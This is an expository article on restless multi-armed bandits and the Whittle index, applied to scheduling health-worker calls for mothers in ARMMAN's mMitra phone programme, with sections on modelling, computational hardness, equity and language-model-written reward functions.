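# Restless bandits for allocating limited interventions among many people

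## The allocation problem and the restless bandit model

A restless multi-armed bandit is a model of a planner who repeatedly divides a small, fixed amount of effort among many people or things, all of which keep changing whether or not they receive any of it. The mathematician Peter Whittle introduced the model under that name in 1988. Researchers have since applied it, mostly in theory, to machine maintenance, communication channels and anti-poaching patrols. More recently they have applied it to public health, where a programme may serve tens of thousands of people but have only enough staff to phone or visit a few hundred of them each week. The planner has to decide whom to contact this week, knowing that the others will keep changing before the next choice.

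### The mMitra programme and its calls

One programme with this problem is mMitra, a free phone service that the Indian maternal and child health non-profit ARMMAN started in 2013, according to its *mMITRA* page. The service plays recorded health advice to women weekly or every two weeks, from pregnancy through the child's infancy. Each woman chooses the language and time of day, and the service tries up to nine times to deliver each message. The full course has 141 messages of one to two minutes, according to the Million Lives Club, which profiles social ventures. Health workers sign women up at antenatal and postnatal clinics, and partner organisations do the same in urban slums. An older ARMMAN page, *mMitra*, gives a total of 3.6 million women, reached through 97 hospitals and 40 partner organisations.

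*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of five years of joint work between ARMMAN and academic and Google researchers, reports that about 90 per cent of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line. The programme once covered nine Indian states but is now smaller. ARMMAN's *Quarterly Impact Report* (2026) lists 38 public health facilities in Mumbai and five hospitals in Pune as of March 2026. ARMMAN also treats mMitra as a testing ground for Kilkari, the much larger messaging service it runs with the Indian health ministry.

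Recorded messages are a practical way to reach women on this scale, but keeping them listening is harder. Roughly 22 per cent drop out within three months, and many who stay hear little. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that about 40 per cent of the women listen for no more than 30 seconds in half of the calls they answer. Some women have only occasional use of a phone, and others do not see why they should keep listening.

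ARMMAN's remedy is a live call from a health worker, known as a service call. The worker explains what the messages are for and can fix practical problems such as a bad time slot, an old phone number or a wrong delivery date (the date determines which message a woman hears). Verma, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding impact of mobile health programs*, followed up women a year after such a call. Of the 306 they reached, 134 remembered it. Half of those said that they listened more regularly after learning more about the programme, and about a fifth credited a corrected date, time slot or number. These answers rely on year-old memories and come only from the minority who remembered the call, so they are better evidence of how a call might help than of how often it does.

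The calls are scarce. In 2023 about 20,000 women were enrolling each month, and the health workers could make 1,000 calls a week, with up to three attempts to reach each woman. That is 52,000 calls a year for 240,000 new enrolments, so even if no woman received a second call, only about one in four or five would receive any. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2021 field trial with an average of 225 calls a week for 7,668 women, enough for about 3 per cent of them each week.

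The researchers first made a one-off prediction of which women would drop out, so that health workers could call them, but they abandoned this approach. Mate and colleagues point out that the list of women at high risk can be far longer than the week's list of calls. A single prediction does not show health workers whom to call this week and whom to leave until later. A woman at high risk of dropping out also may not benefit from a call. If her phone belongs to a relative who is always out, for example, she may be almost certain to stop listening, and a call may do nothing about it. The planner therefore needs to estimate how each woman's listening would change over time with a call and without one. ARMMAN began using the restless bandit for this in April 2022, in a scheduling system named SAHELI.

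### States, actions and policies

The model starts with one person, whose *state* summarizes her situation at the beginning of a period. For ARMMAN, the period is a week and there are two states. A woman is engaged if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds during the week, and not engaged otherwise. The planner then takes one of two *actions*, active (call her, written 1) or passive (leave her alone, written 0).

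A *Markov process* moves from state to state at random, with chances that depend only on its current state. If a woman's listening is a Markov process, then her chance of being engaged next week is the same whether this is her first engaged week or her twentieth. This is a strong assumption about a person, but it greatly simplifies the problem because the planner needs to know only her current state.

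A *Markov decision process* extends a Markov chain by adding a choice of action that affects the chances of moving between states. Its central part is a table of transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), each giving the chance of moving from state s to state s′ under action a. In an invented example, a woman who is not engaged might have a 10 per cent chance of re-engaging next week without a call and a 40 per cent chance with one.

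The planner also assigns each state s a *reward* R(s), the value of spending one period in that state. In mMitra, an engaged week is worth 1 and any other week is worth 0. A *discount factor* β, at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the value of later rewards, so an engaged week t weeks from now counts as β to the power t. With β = 0.9, an engaged week ten weeks away counts for about 0.35, and a woman who stays engaged forever contributes a total reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite and gives some preference to earlier results. Some authors, including Whittle, instead maximise the long-run average reward per period.

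A *policy* is a rule that names an action for every state. One woman with two states and two actions allows four policies: never call, always call, call only when she is not engaged, call only when she is engaged. To find the best, one computes the value V(s) of each state, meaning the total discounted reward that the best policy can expect from there. The values satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

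V(s) = max over a of { R(s) + β × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) }

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words, a state is worth this week's reward plus the discounted worth of wherever the woman is likely to be next week, under the better of the two actions. There is one equation for each state, so a computer solves the one-woman problem instantly. It is also a pointless problem. If calls help and cost nothing, the answer is to call her every week.

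### Many people, one budget

It stops being pointless when there are many women and few calls. The general model has N *arms*, a word inherited from slot machines, and each arm is a Markov decision process for one person. Arm i has its own states, its own transition probabilities P_i and its own rewards R_i. At the start of each period t the planner looks at all N states and chooses an action a_i,t, either 0 or 1, for every arm, subject to the budget

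a_1,t + a_2,t + … + a_N,t ≤ K.

The aim is to maximise the expected discounted reward, summed over all arms and all periods. In the 2021 trial, N was 7,668 and K averaged 225.

The budget applies separately to each period, so the planner cannot save this week's calls for a later week. The budget is also the only link between the arms. Once the planner has chosen the actions, each woman moves between states according to her own probabilities, regardless of what happens to the others. This assumption would fail if, for example, two neighbours reminded each other to listen.

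*Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, a review by Niño-Mora (2023), follows Whittle in writing the budget as an equality, so the planner must activate the full number of arms in every period. Verma and colleagues allow the planner to activate fewer. The difference matters only if an intervention can do harm, because otherwise the planner loses nothing by using the whole budget.

The model also assumes that the planner knows each person's state and transition probabilities. ARMMAN knows each woman's state from the phone company's records of how long she listened, but it did not have the transition probabilities, and estimating them was a large part of the work.

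### Arms that stand still and arms that move

The restless bandit extends an older problem, the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces several slot machines and plays one at a time. The name comes from "one-armed bandit," slang for a slot machine. Niño-Mora traces the scientific problem to William Thompson, who in 1933 asked how to divide patients between two treatments with unknown success rates so that fewer of them end up with the worse one. In the 1950s, Herbert Robbins took up the two-treatment problem, and Bellman studied a version with discounting and an unlimited future.

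These problems are about learning, but they can be treated like those of a planner who knows the probabilities, because the planner's evidence can itself serve as the state. If a treatment has had seven successes and three failures so far, its state is "seven and three", and one more patient moves it to "eight and three" or "seven and four". A treatment that nobody tries produces no evidence, so its state does not change. This is why, in the classic bandit, an arm's state changes only when the planner plays it.

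The problem had a reputation for being intractable until John Gittins and David Jones solved it in the 1970s. They showed that each arm has a number, now known as the Gittins index, which depends only on that arm's current state, rewards and transition probabilities. When the planner plays one arm per period and discounts the future, always playing the arm with the highest index is optimal. The index is the best rate of reward that the arm can offer to someone free to stop playing it at a well-chosen moment:

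index = max over stopping times τ ≥ 1 of { expected discounted reward before τ ÷ expected discounted time before τ }

Suppose an arm gives no reward on the first play, 10 on the second and nothing after that, with β = 0.9. Stopping after one play gives a rate of 0. Stopping after two gives 9 ÷ 1.9, or about 4.7, which is the highest possible rate and therefore the arm's index. Another arm that gives 4 on every play has index 4. Under the index rule, the planner plays the first arm twice and then switches to the other for good, for a total discounted reward of 9 + 0.81 × 40 = 41.4. A planner who considered only the next reward would always play the other arm, for a total of 40.

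The index works because an arm does not change while it waits to be chosen. Delaying an arm only postpones the rewards it offers, so the planner can split a problem with a thousand arms into a thousand small ones, assess each arm separately, and then compare the results.

Whittle's 1988 paper, subtitled "Activity allocation in a changing world", let passive arms change state too, with their own transition probabilities, and let the planner activate any fixed number of arms per period instead of one. Niño-Mora notes that O'Flaherty considered the same model independently. Letting passive arms change made the model applicable to many more practical problems, since machines wear out while the mechanic is elsewhere and patients get better or worse between visits. Whittle recognised that index rules are in general no longer optimal in this model.

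Mate and colleagues distinguish two types of mothers in mMitra: "self-correcting" women, who miss messages now and then but come back without help, and "non-recoverable" women, who may be gone for good once they stop. They define a woman as non-recoverable if, when she is not engaged and receives no call, her chance of being engaged the next week is below 20 per cent. This described 48 per cent of the women in their trial. Calling a self-correcting woman may gain almost nothing, because she would have come back anyway. In simulations that mixed the two types in deliberately difficult proportions, a rule that maximised engagement in the coming week alone did worse than calling women at random.

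Looking further ahead improves an index but cannot make it perfect. The value of calling someone now depends on what happens if the call waits, and how long it waits depends on who else needs one. Suppose a health worker can make one call a week. Calling Asha would gain five weeks of listening, but only if the call comes this week, because her number is about to lapse. Calling Bina would gain six weeks if the call comes this week or next, but after that she can't be reached either. If these are the only two people, the worker should call Asha first and Bina second, which gains eleven weeks in all. Starting with Bina gains only six. Any index that gives the right answer here therefore has to rank Asha above Bina.

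A third woman, Chitra, is away this week and would gain ten weeks from a call next week, but nothing from a call at any other time. Next week's call should go to her, and this week's should go to Bina rather than Asha, because 6 + 10 is more than 5 + 10. Adding Chitra reverses the ranking of Asha and Bina, although neither woman's circumstances have changed. No score computed from each woman's own circumstances can reproduce this reversal, and discounting fixes the problem only if β is below one sixth. The budget is one call at a time, as in the classic bandit, so changes in the waiting arms are enough to make an index fail. If each woman's situation and potential gain stayed the same until she was called, the worker would call Chitra, then Bina, then Asha, and the only loss would come from delay.

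### The size of the exact problem

Without an optimal index, the planner must again treat the whole population as one large Markov decision process, whose state is the list of every woman's state. Since each woman has two possible states, N women have 2^N combinations. Bellman's equation still applies, with one equation for each combination.

With N = 20, there are 1,048,576 joint states. If one woman can be called each week, there are 20 choices, and a single naive pass through the equations adds up about 2 × 10^13 terms (a million states, 20 choices, a million possible next states), which is heavy but feasible. With N = 1,000, there are about 10^301 joint states, far more than the estimated 10^80 or so atoms in the observable universe. The number of choices also grows. There are about 2.4 × 10^57 ways to pick 30 women out of 1,000, roughly the proportion that the 2021 trial could call.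 For the trial's 7,668 women, the number of joint states has 2,309 digits. Faster computers barely help because each additional woman doubles the number of states, so a computer a million times faster could handle only about twenty more women.

Treating similar women as identical reduces the work, but not enough. SAHELI sorts women into 20 groups with shared transition probabilities. If 1,000 women fall into 20 groups of 50, the planner needs to know only how many in each group are engaged, a number from 0 to 50, but that still leaves 51 to the power 20 combinations, or about 10^34. Writing the problem in another form doesn't help either. Bertsimas and Niño-Mora (1994), in *Restless Bandits, Linear Programming Relaxations and a Primal-Dual Heuristic*, constructed a sequence of N linear programs, which are optimisation problems that computers handle well. Each approximates the original problem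 at least as closely as the one before, but only the last is exact, and its size grows exponentially with N.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994) proved in *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control* that the restless bandit problem is PSPACE-hard. This is strong reason to think that the problem has no shortcut like the Gittins index, which solves the classic bandit without enumerating its joint states. The size of the table alone does not prove that the problem is hard, because the classic bandit has just as many joint states.

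PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, with no limit on time. It includes every problem in NP, where a computer can check a proposed solution quickly even if finding one is slow. It also includes many problems that seem harder, such as working out who wins certain board games on an arbitrarily large board. The restless bandit problem is PSPACE-hard, which means that one can quickly translate any problem in PSPACE into a restless bandit. A fast exact method for restless bandits would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, and computer scientists widely believe that no such method exists.

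The hardness proof does not rely on randomness. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis let the planner play one arm per period and made every transition deterministic, with one fixed rule for the arm being played and another for all the waiting arms. The problem is PSPACE-hard even though the planner can predict the result of every choice. As with Asha, Bina and Chitra, the difficulty lies in scheduling plays across many arms that keep changing even when they are not played.

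The theorem has limits that matter for ARMMAN. It covers the worst case and allows arms with many states, so it does not settle how hard the problem is when every arm has two. It also applies only to exact solutions, which leaves open how close a simple rule can come to the optimum. Whittle had already proposed such a rule in 1988. He required the budget to hold only on average, which lets the planner calculate a value for intervening with each person separately. The planner then applies the actual budget by choosing the K people with the highest values, now called Whittle indices.

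## Describing one person as a Markov process

To work out the value of calling a woman, the planner first needs a model of how she listens. To build it, the planner chooses a period, a set of states, a set of actions and a reward.

### From phone records to four probabilities

The period is a week because ARMMAN plans by the week. SAHELI produces a new list of women at the start of each week and divides it among the available health workers. If the period were a day, most periods would pass without a message, and so without any new information about the woman. A woman who stopped listening in the first week of a monthly period would have to wait for the next month's list.

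ARMMAN's experts helped set the 30-second threshold for an engaged week. The average message lasts a minute, according to Verma and colleagues, so a woman has to hear about half of one. Under this rule, listening for 31 seconds counts the same as hearing a full message, but the model stays small. A model with M states and two actions needs 2M(M − 1) separate probabilities for each person, which is four with two states, 12 with three and 180 with ten. The researchers have to estimate these probabilities from women who have received few calls or none.

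The only actions are to call or not to call, so the health worker decides what to say on the call. The reward is R(s) = s, where state 1 is engaged and state 0 is not engaged, so each engaged week adds 1. ARMMAN cares more about whether mothers act on the advice, for example by taking iron tablets, but it can learn that only by interviewing them, which is too slow and expensive for choosing whom to call each week.

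These choices leave four probabilities for each woman, one for each combination of state and action, giving her chance of being engaged next week. An invented mother, Meena, might have the following values.

| Meena's state this week | Chance of being engaged next week, no call | Chance with a call | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not engaged | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Engaged | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

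Her *uplift* is how much a call raises her chance of being engaged next week. Her *persistence* is the difference between the two rows under the same action, which is 0.60 without a call and 0.40 with one. High persistence means her current state tends to last.

We can simulate Meena by hand, starting in week 0, when she is not engaged. For each later week, we draw a random number between 0 and 1 and count her as engaged if it is below her chance of being engaged that week. The table shows two runs with the same random numbers, one with no calls and one with a single call in week 0.

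| Week | Random number | No call: chance and result | One call: chance and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.10, not engaged | 0.40, engaged |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.10, not engaged | 0.70, engaged |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.10, not engaged | 0.70, engaged |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.10, not engaged | 0.70, not engaged |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.10, engaged | 0.10, engaged |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.70, engaged | 0.70, engaged |

The call gives Meena three more weeks of engagement. In week 4 she is not engaged in either history, and the two histories are identical from then on because her chances of being engaged the next week depend only on her current state.

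If Meena's chance of being engaged in one week is x, her chance the following week without a call is 0.10 + 0.60x. If she is disengaged in week 0 and gets no calls, her chances in weeks 1 to 4 are 0.10, 0.16, 0.20 and 0.22. With a single call in week 0, they are 0.40, 0.34, 0.30 and 0.28. The gap starts at her uplift, 0.30, and shrinks each week to 60 per cent of its previous size, so the call adds an average of 0.30 ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.75 engaged weeks. If she is already engaged when the call comes, it adds only 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25.

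The same equation gives the long-run share of weeks in which she is engaged. Without calls, the share x satisfies x = 0.10 + 0.60x, so x = 0.25. If she receives a call every week, x = 0.40 + 0.40x, so x is two thirds. Calling her only in weeks when she is not engaged gives a share of 4/7, or 57 per cent, and requires calls in only 43 per cent of weeks. Calling her every week instead more than doubles the number of calls but raises the share by only about ten percentage points.

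### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation for Meena leaves out everyone else, but a network outage can affect many women at once. Verma, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs*, traced sudden peaks and dips in the engagement of whole groups of women to events such as outages. They removed any group whose three-week average engagement changed by more than 20 per cent within a week. This keeps past outages from distorting the estimated probabilities, but during the next outage, women who could not receive a message will still look as if they have stopped listening.

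The planner must also know each woman's state. ARMMAN has listening records for every phone, but the person holding the phone may not be the mother. In the follow-up survey about service calls, four of the 134 people who remembered the call said they had not asked their wives whether it had helped. A woman also counts as not engaged if her number is wrong or out of service, in which case a call achieves nothing. SAHELI therefore leaves out anyone who has not listened to a message for six weeks, although this must also exclude some women who have just lost interest. In other programmes, planners may see a person's state only when they make contact, so between contacts they have to work with a probability for each state.

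In the model, a call directly changes only Meena's chance of being engaged next week. Some real calls also directly affect later weeks. If the health worker moves the messages to a better time slot, Meena may find it easier to listen in every later week, and the gain could be far more than 0.75 weeks.

In SAHELI's pilot tests, Verma and colleagues found that 30 per cent of women who were not engaged became engaged after a first call, but only 20 per cent did after a repeat call three weeks later. Some of this drop may be because women who responded well to the first call are less likely to need a second. Either way, a woman's response depends on whether she has already had a call, and the two states do not include this information.

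The team added "sleeping states" that a woman must pass through after a call before she can receive another. A gap of η weeks requires 2η + 2 states, so the original three-week gap needed eight. The 12-week gap that replaced it needed 26, until the team simplified the calculation by treating a woman's first call as her last. A Markov model can account for any limited piece of history by including it in the state, but each addition means more probabilities to estimate.

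### Probabilities that drift

The model also keeps Meena's four probabilities fixed while she is enrolled, even though she may give birth, change phones or return to work. Engagement can fall without any drift in these probabilities. Suppose 1,000 women with Meena's probabilities all start out engaged and receive no calls. On average, 700 would be engaged after one week, 520 after two and 412 after three, and the number would keep falling towards 250. It would be better evidence of drift if women in the same state listened at different rates during pregnancy and after the birth.

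Two papers from 2025 adapt the Whittle rule to transition probabilities that drift and that the planner must learn. Both limit the drift with a *variation budget* V. For each state and action, the sizes of the changes in an arm's transition probabilities are added up over the possible next states, and the largest of these sums is the amount of the budget used in that period. If Meena's chance of re-engaging without a call fell from 0.10 to 0.08, her chance of staying disengaged would rise from 0.90 to 0.92, and the change would use up 0.04.

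Both methods estimate the probabilities from a *sliding window* of recent periods and ignore older data. A short window keeps up with changes but contains few observations, so the best length depends on how fast the probabilities drift. Both methods also plan optimistically, using the probabilities that give the highest expected reward among those that fit the recent data. This leads the planner to try arms about which little is known.

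Hung, Hsieh and Wang (2025), in *Non-Stationary Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Provable Guarantee*, give each arm its own window. They prove that *regret*, the total shortfall compared with a planner who always knows the current probabilities, grows no faster than N² × V^(1/4) × T^(3/4) over T periods, ignoring logarithmic factors. Shisher, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels*, let the probabilities change only between episodes, each lasting a fixed number of periods. Their limit on regret grows as V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where T is now the number of episodes. If the planner does not know V, a second bandit algorithm chooses among several guesses. In simulations that included wireless scheduling, their method had lower regret than three alternatives, including a Whittle method that assumes fixed probabilities.

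These guarantees would mean little for ARMMAN. Both papers measure regret in a relaxed problem where the budget is not a strict weekly limit. Even there, with V fixed, Hung and colleagues' bound on the average shortfall halves only when T becomes 16 times as long, and a mother is enrolled for a couple of years at most. If the drift continues at a steady pace, V grows in proportion to T, and neither paper's bound rules out a constant loss in every period. The planner would also have to pool data from many similar women, because at the 2021 trial's rate of calling 3 per cent of women a week, most would receive no calls in a ten-week window.

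### What an engaged week is worth

The reward R(s) = s gives every woman's engaged week the same value. The planner therefore favours the women whose listening increases most after a call, and they may not be the ones who most need the advice. Suppose another mother, Lata, is much poorer than Meena. She has the same persistence, but her uplift when she is not engaged is 0.25 instead of 0.30. A call then gains 0.625 engaged weeks for Lata and 0.75 for Meena, so if neither is engaged and the planner has only one call, it chooses Meena. It would choose Lata only if it valued her engaged weeks at more than 1.2 times Meena's.

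*Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with a limited supply of blood sugar monitors for people with diabetes. One group is comfortable with technology and improves quickly with a monitor, a second improves more slowly, and a third improves with or without one. A planner who maximises total improvement sends the monitors to the first group, and the second falls further behind. A person who responds only slightly less well than others may never receive anything.

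The evidence is mixed on whether this happened at ARMMAN. Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*, interviewed staff and learned that the system gave similar priority to mothers at very different levels of risk. ARMMAN scores risk from 0 to 3, with one point each for low education, low income and not owning a phone. In data from 2021, a large share of the calls went to women scoring 0 or 1, who often have other sources of help.

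After SAHELI's launch, however, Verma and colleagues found that women with no formal education made up 2.8 per cent of those enrolled but 5.5 per cent of those called. Women from households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month made up about 30 per cent of those enrolled but almost 40 per cent of those called. These findings can both be true, because a system can favour poorer women relative to their numbers and still make many calls to better-off ones. ARMMAN wanted the poorer women to have priority, but the reward did not ensure it. The system favoured them only because the model happened to predict larger gains from calling them.

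### Learning the reward from a planner's instructions

The obvious remedy, setting different rewards by hand, can go wrong. Jain and colleagues tried giving low-risk women a reward of 0.3 in both states, so that calling them would gain nothing, while high-risk women kept the usual rewards of 0 and 1. In simulations, this moved calls to the high-risk group but did not spread them within it, and 388 of the 597 high-risk women had no chance of ever receiving a call.

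WHIRL uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the rewards that would explain a set of decisions. This normally requires an expert to demonstrate good decisions, but nobody can decide by hand which of thousands of women to call each week. WHIRL instead needs only a general instruction.

1. A manager looks at which types of women received calls over the past ten weeks and gives an instruction, such as to move calls from risk scores 0 and 1 to scores 2 and 3.
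2. The program rewrites the past ten weeks to match. In each week it takes calls from randomly chosen women in the first group and gives them to randomly chosen women in the second. It changes only the calls and leaves everyone's listening as it was.
3. It then searches for a reward for each woman in each state that makes the Whittle rule as likely as possible to choose the calls in the rewritten history. It starts with all rewards at zero and adjusts them in small steps.
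4. It simulates the coming weeks under the old and new rewards. The manager approves the result or gives a new instruction.

Jain and colleagues tested WHIRL on records of 2,127 women in Mumbai, with 71 calls a week. With the risk instruction, simulated calls moved strongly towards high-risk women, and only seven of the 597 high-risk women had no chance of a call. High-risk women also listened slightly more. When the manager capped the transfer at 30 calls a week, they received 18 per cent more calls and listened to 0.3 per cent more messages. In another test, women who did not own their phones received 54 per cent more calls and listened to 1 per cent more messages. Because there are so few calls, most listening happens without them, so even a large change in priorities has little effect on a group's total listening.

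A second version of WHIRL used eight states, each recording whether a woman had listened in each of the past three weeks. State 100, for example, means that she listened three weeks ago but not since. Because the messages repeat some content, the aim was for each woman to hear at least one in any three weeks, and perfect listening mattered less. The manager asked to move all calls to women in states 000, 100 and 010. In the simulation, women spent less time in both 000 and 111 and more time in the states between. Calls to women in state 110 also increased, although the manager had not asked for this. Jain and colleagues think this happened because a woman in 110 who misses a week moves to 100, one step from 000.

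*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets the planner state a priority in ordinary words. Google's Gemini Pro, a language model, receives the request and a list of the facts known about each woman, then writes several possible reward functions as code. A simulator works out a calling policy for each function and reports how the engaged weeks are divided by age, income and education. The language model picks the function whose results best match the request and starts another round from it.

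The researchers tested 16 requests on simulated women based on ARMMAN data. For each request, they wrote down the reward they intended and used it to score the resulting policies, with 0 for calling women at random and 1 for a policy trained on the intended reward. The Decision-Language Model averaged 0.93, compared with 0.57 for the usual reward and 0.87 for the language model's first attempts.

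The language model's rewards could still differ greatly from the intended ones. For a request to favour older mothers, the intended reward made an engaged week in the oldest group worth 21 times as much as one in any other group. In one example, the language model's reward made it worth only 1.2 times as much. The language model also misinterpreted some vague requests. The researchers used "technically challenged" to mean women who relied on a husband's or relative's phone, but the language model sometimes chose women who could not read or who took their messages in the evening. A real planner would have no written intended reward to compare against, so they would have to spot such mistakes in the simulated results.

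Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, found that when a request favoured two groups at once, the Decision-Language Model sometimes helped one a great deal and harmed the other, even when it had also written a reward that was better for both. A request to favour low-income women also reduced engagement among highly educated women, whom the request had not mentioned. Their solution lets the language model write the rewards but not choose between them. A separate program scores each reward against each goal, and the planner decides whether to pick the one with the highest total score, the highest product of scores or the best result for the worst-served goal.

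They tested this on simulated groups of 2,100 women with 210 calls a week, using ARMMAN's records for listening without calls and invented figures for the effect of a call. The favoured groups' gains totalled 13.1 per cent, compared with 6.8 per cent under the Decision-Language Model. When they added the goal of leaving other groups alone, unintended shifts fell by about two thirds and the gain rose to 15.4 per cent. An extra goal should not normally make the first one easier to reach, so the program's scores are probably only a rough guide to the actual gains.

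Later work has tried to run the method with fewer resources. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, point out that non-profits with sensitive data often cannot use large commercial language models. They trained a language model on judgements of which of two reward functions better fitted a request, and allowed for errors in those judgements. In simulation, the model performed about as well as the Decision-Language Model without repeated rounds. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same kind of task to test a training method.

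No one has used these systems to choose calls for real mothers. In their 2026 review, Verma and colleagues still give ARMMAN's reward as R(s) = s and mention steering with a language model only as a topic for further research.

### Equity between groups

A planner can also add fairness constraints without changing the rewards. Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, use constraints to give different people or communities a fair share of interventions, and report no significant loss in overall results. Killian and colleagues object that guaranteeing everyone a minimum chance of an intervention does not guarantee balanced outcomes. In their diabetes example, such a guarantee would send monitors to people who would have improved anyway.

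One proposal is to judge a policy by how well each group does. Suppose there are two interventions to divide between two groups. With b interventions, the first group reaches a total reward of 2b + 1 and the second reaches 4(b + 1).

| Aim | Interventions (first group, second group) | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0, 2 | 1 and 12 | 13 |
| Best result for the worse-off group (*maximin*) | 2, 0 | 5 and 4 | 9 |
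| Highest product of the rewards (*Nash welfare*) | 1, 1 | 3 and 8 | 11 |

For maximin, the algorithm assigns the week's interventions one at a time, each to the group with the lowest expected reward per person. For Nash welfare, each intervention goes to the group whose reward would rise by the largest proportion, with a correction for group size. The Whittle rule then chooses people within each group. Maximin can waste interventions when the worst-off group barely responds to them, as happened in one of the simulations. Nash welfare avoided this by giving more interventions to groups that did respond.

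In a simulated maternal health programme with three groups, these policies reduced the total reward by at most 15 per cent and made the groups' results two to four times more equal on the Gini index. That programme could reach 60 of its 200 mothers each week, ten times the proportion in ARMMAN's 2021 trial. With as few calls as ARMMAN had, both the loss of reward and the gain in equality would probably be much smaller, because calls would account for so little of each group's listening.

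## Computing the Whittle index

The planner now has a reward and a set of transition probabilities for every woman. To compute Whittle indices from them, the planner first loosens the weekly budget.

### From a weekly limit to a price

Suppose ARMMAN could save calls for later weeks or borrow from them, as long as it made no more than K calls a week on average. With discounting, later calls count for less, just as later rewards do, so the new rule is

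E[ Σ over t of β^t × (a_1,t + … + a_N,t) ] ≤ K ÷ (1 − β).

Any policy that makes at most K calls in every week also obeys this looser rule. The value of the best policy under the looser rule is therefore an upper limit on what any policy that keeps to the weekly limit can achieve.

The next step, known as a Lagrangian relaxation, replaces the rule with a price. As Niño-Mora explains, Whittle's price takes the form of a *passive subsidy* λ, a hypothetical payment for each week in which the planner leaves a person alone. Charging λ for every call would lead to the same choices, because the two schemes differ only by a fixed λ per person per week. The planner now maximises

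The Whittle index comes from relaxing the limit of K interventions per time step among N people, so that the limit holds only in expected discounted total. For a given policy, the relaxed objective is Σ over i of E[ Σ over t of β^t × (R_i(s_i,t) + λ(1 − a_i,t)) ] − λ(N − K) ÷ (1 − β). Here β is the discount factor, R_i(s_i,t) is the reward from person i's state at time t, and a_i,t is 1 if that person receives an intervention and 0 otherwise. The multiplier λ acts as a subsidy for not intervening. For a fixed λ, the last term is constant, so the problem can be solved separately for each person. The Whittle index of a state is the λ at which intervening and not intervening have equal value in that state.

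The last term is a constant. The rest is a sum with one part for each woman, and nothing links the parts. For the 2021 trial, a problem with 2^7,668 joint states becomes 7,668 problems with two states each. Each woman has her own Bellman equation:

V(s) = R(s) + max { λ + β × Σ P(s′ | s, 0) × V(s′), β × Σ P(s′ | s, 1) × V(s′) }

The planner can either leave her alone and collect the subsidy or call her. The planner calls her every week if calls help and the subsidy is zero, and never calls if the subsidy is huge. The *Whittle index* of a state is the subsidy at which the two options are equally good. For mMitra it is measured in engaged weeks, so an index of 0.85 means a call is worth 0.85 of an engaged week now.

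To stay within the real budget, the planner looks up the index of each woman's current state every week and calls the K women with the highest indices. The index rule is a heuristic under this budget, since it is exactly optimal only for the looser one. Under further conditions, though, its loss per person under the real budget shrinks to zero as N and K grow together.

### When the index exists

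The definition assumes that each state has a single switching point. *Indexability* is the condition that, as the subsidy rises, the best action in any state only switches from "intervene" to "leave alone". Not every problem meets this condition, although a higher subsidy for leaving people alone would seem to make intervening less attractive.

*Conditions for indexability of restless bandits and an O(K^3) algorithm* (Akbarzadeh and Mahajan, 2020) shows that this intuition is partly right. The expected cost of any fixed policy is a straight line when plotted against the price of an intervention, and the slope is the expected discounted number of interventions. As the price rises, the best policy moves to flatter lines, so this number never increases. However, it can fall while interventions move from one state to another.

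Gast, Gaujal and Khun (2022), in *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time*, give an example with three states. When the penalty for intervening is 0.6, the best policy intervenes only in state 1, and when it is 0.7, the best policy intervenes only in state 3. State 3 is worth an intervention at the higher penalty but not at the lower one, so no single number can serve as its index. They also tighten the definition of indexability, because older versions did not specify which policy counts when several are equally good. In their version, if any optimal policy intervenes in a state at one penalty, every optimal policy must intervene in that state at any lower penalty.

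To see how common such failures are, they generated and tested 100,000 random arms of each size. In a dense arm, any state can lead to any other, while in a tridiagonal arm a state can lead only to itself and its immediate neighbours.

| Number of states | Indexable dense arms | Indexable tridiagonal arms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99,883 | 98,731 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 54,129 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 1,823 |

Models that add history to a person's state are usually sparse. In WHIRL's eight-state version, for example, a woman in state 110 can move only to 101 or 100. Results from random arms are a poor guide to models with such a regular structure, but they are a good reason to run the test whenever a planner adds states.

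Researchers try to prove indexability in advance for a whole family of models. When the states have a natural order, such as from worse to better health, they usually start by showing that, for each subsidy, some *threshold policy* is optimal. Such a policy intervenes on one side of a cut-off and not on the other. They then show that the cut-off moves in one direction as the subsidy rises. Niño-Mora points out that many papers assume the first step without proving it.

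His own method, based on *partial conservation laws*, avoids proving the steps separately. It compares intervening now with waiting one period, assuming the planner follows the same threshold policy afterwards. The difference in discounted reward is the *marginal reward*, and that in the discounted number of interventions is the *marginal work*. The marginal work is often not exactly 1, because intervening now may make a later intervention unnecessary. If the marginal work is always positive, and the ratio of marginal reward to marginal work comes out in the right order as an algorithm goes through the states, then threshold policies are optimal, the arm is indexable and the ratio is the Whittle index. Models with continuous states need a further condition.

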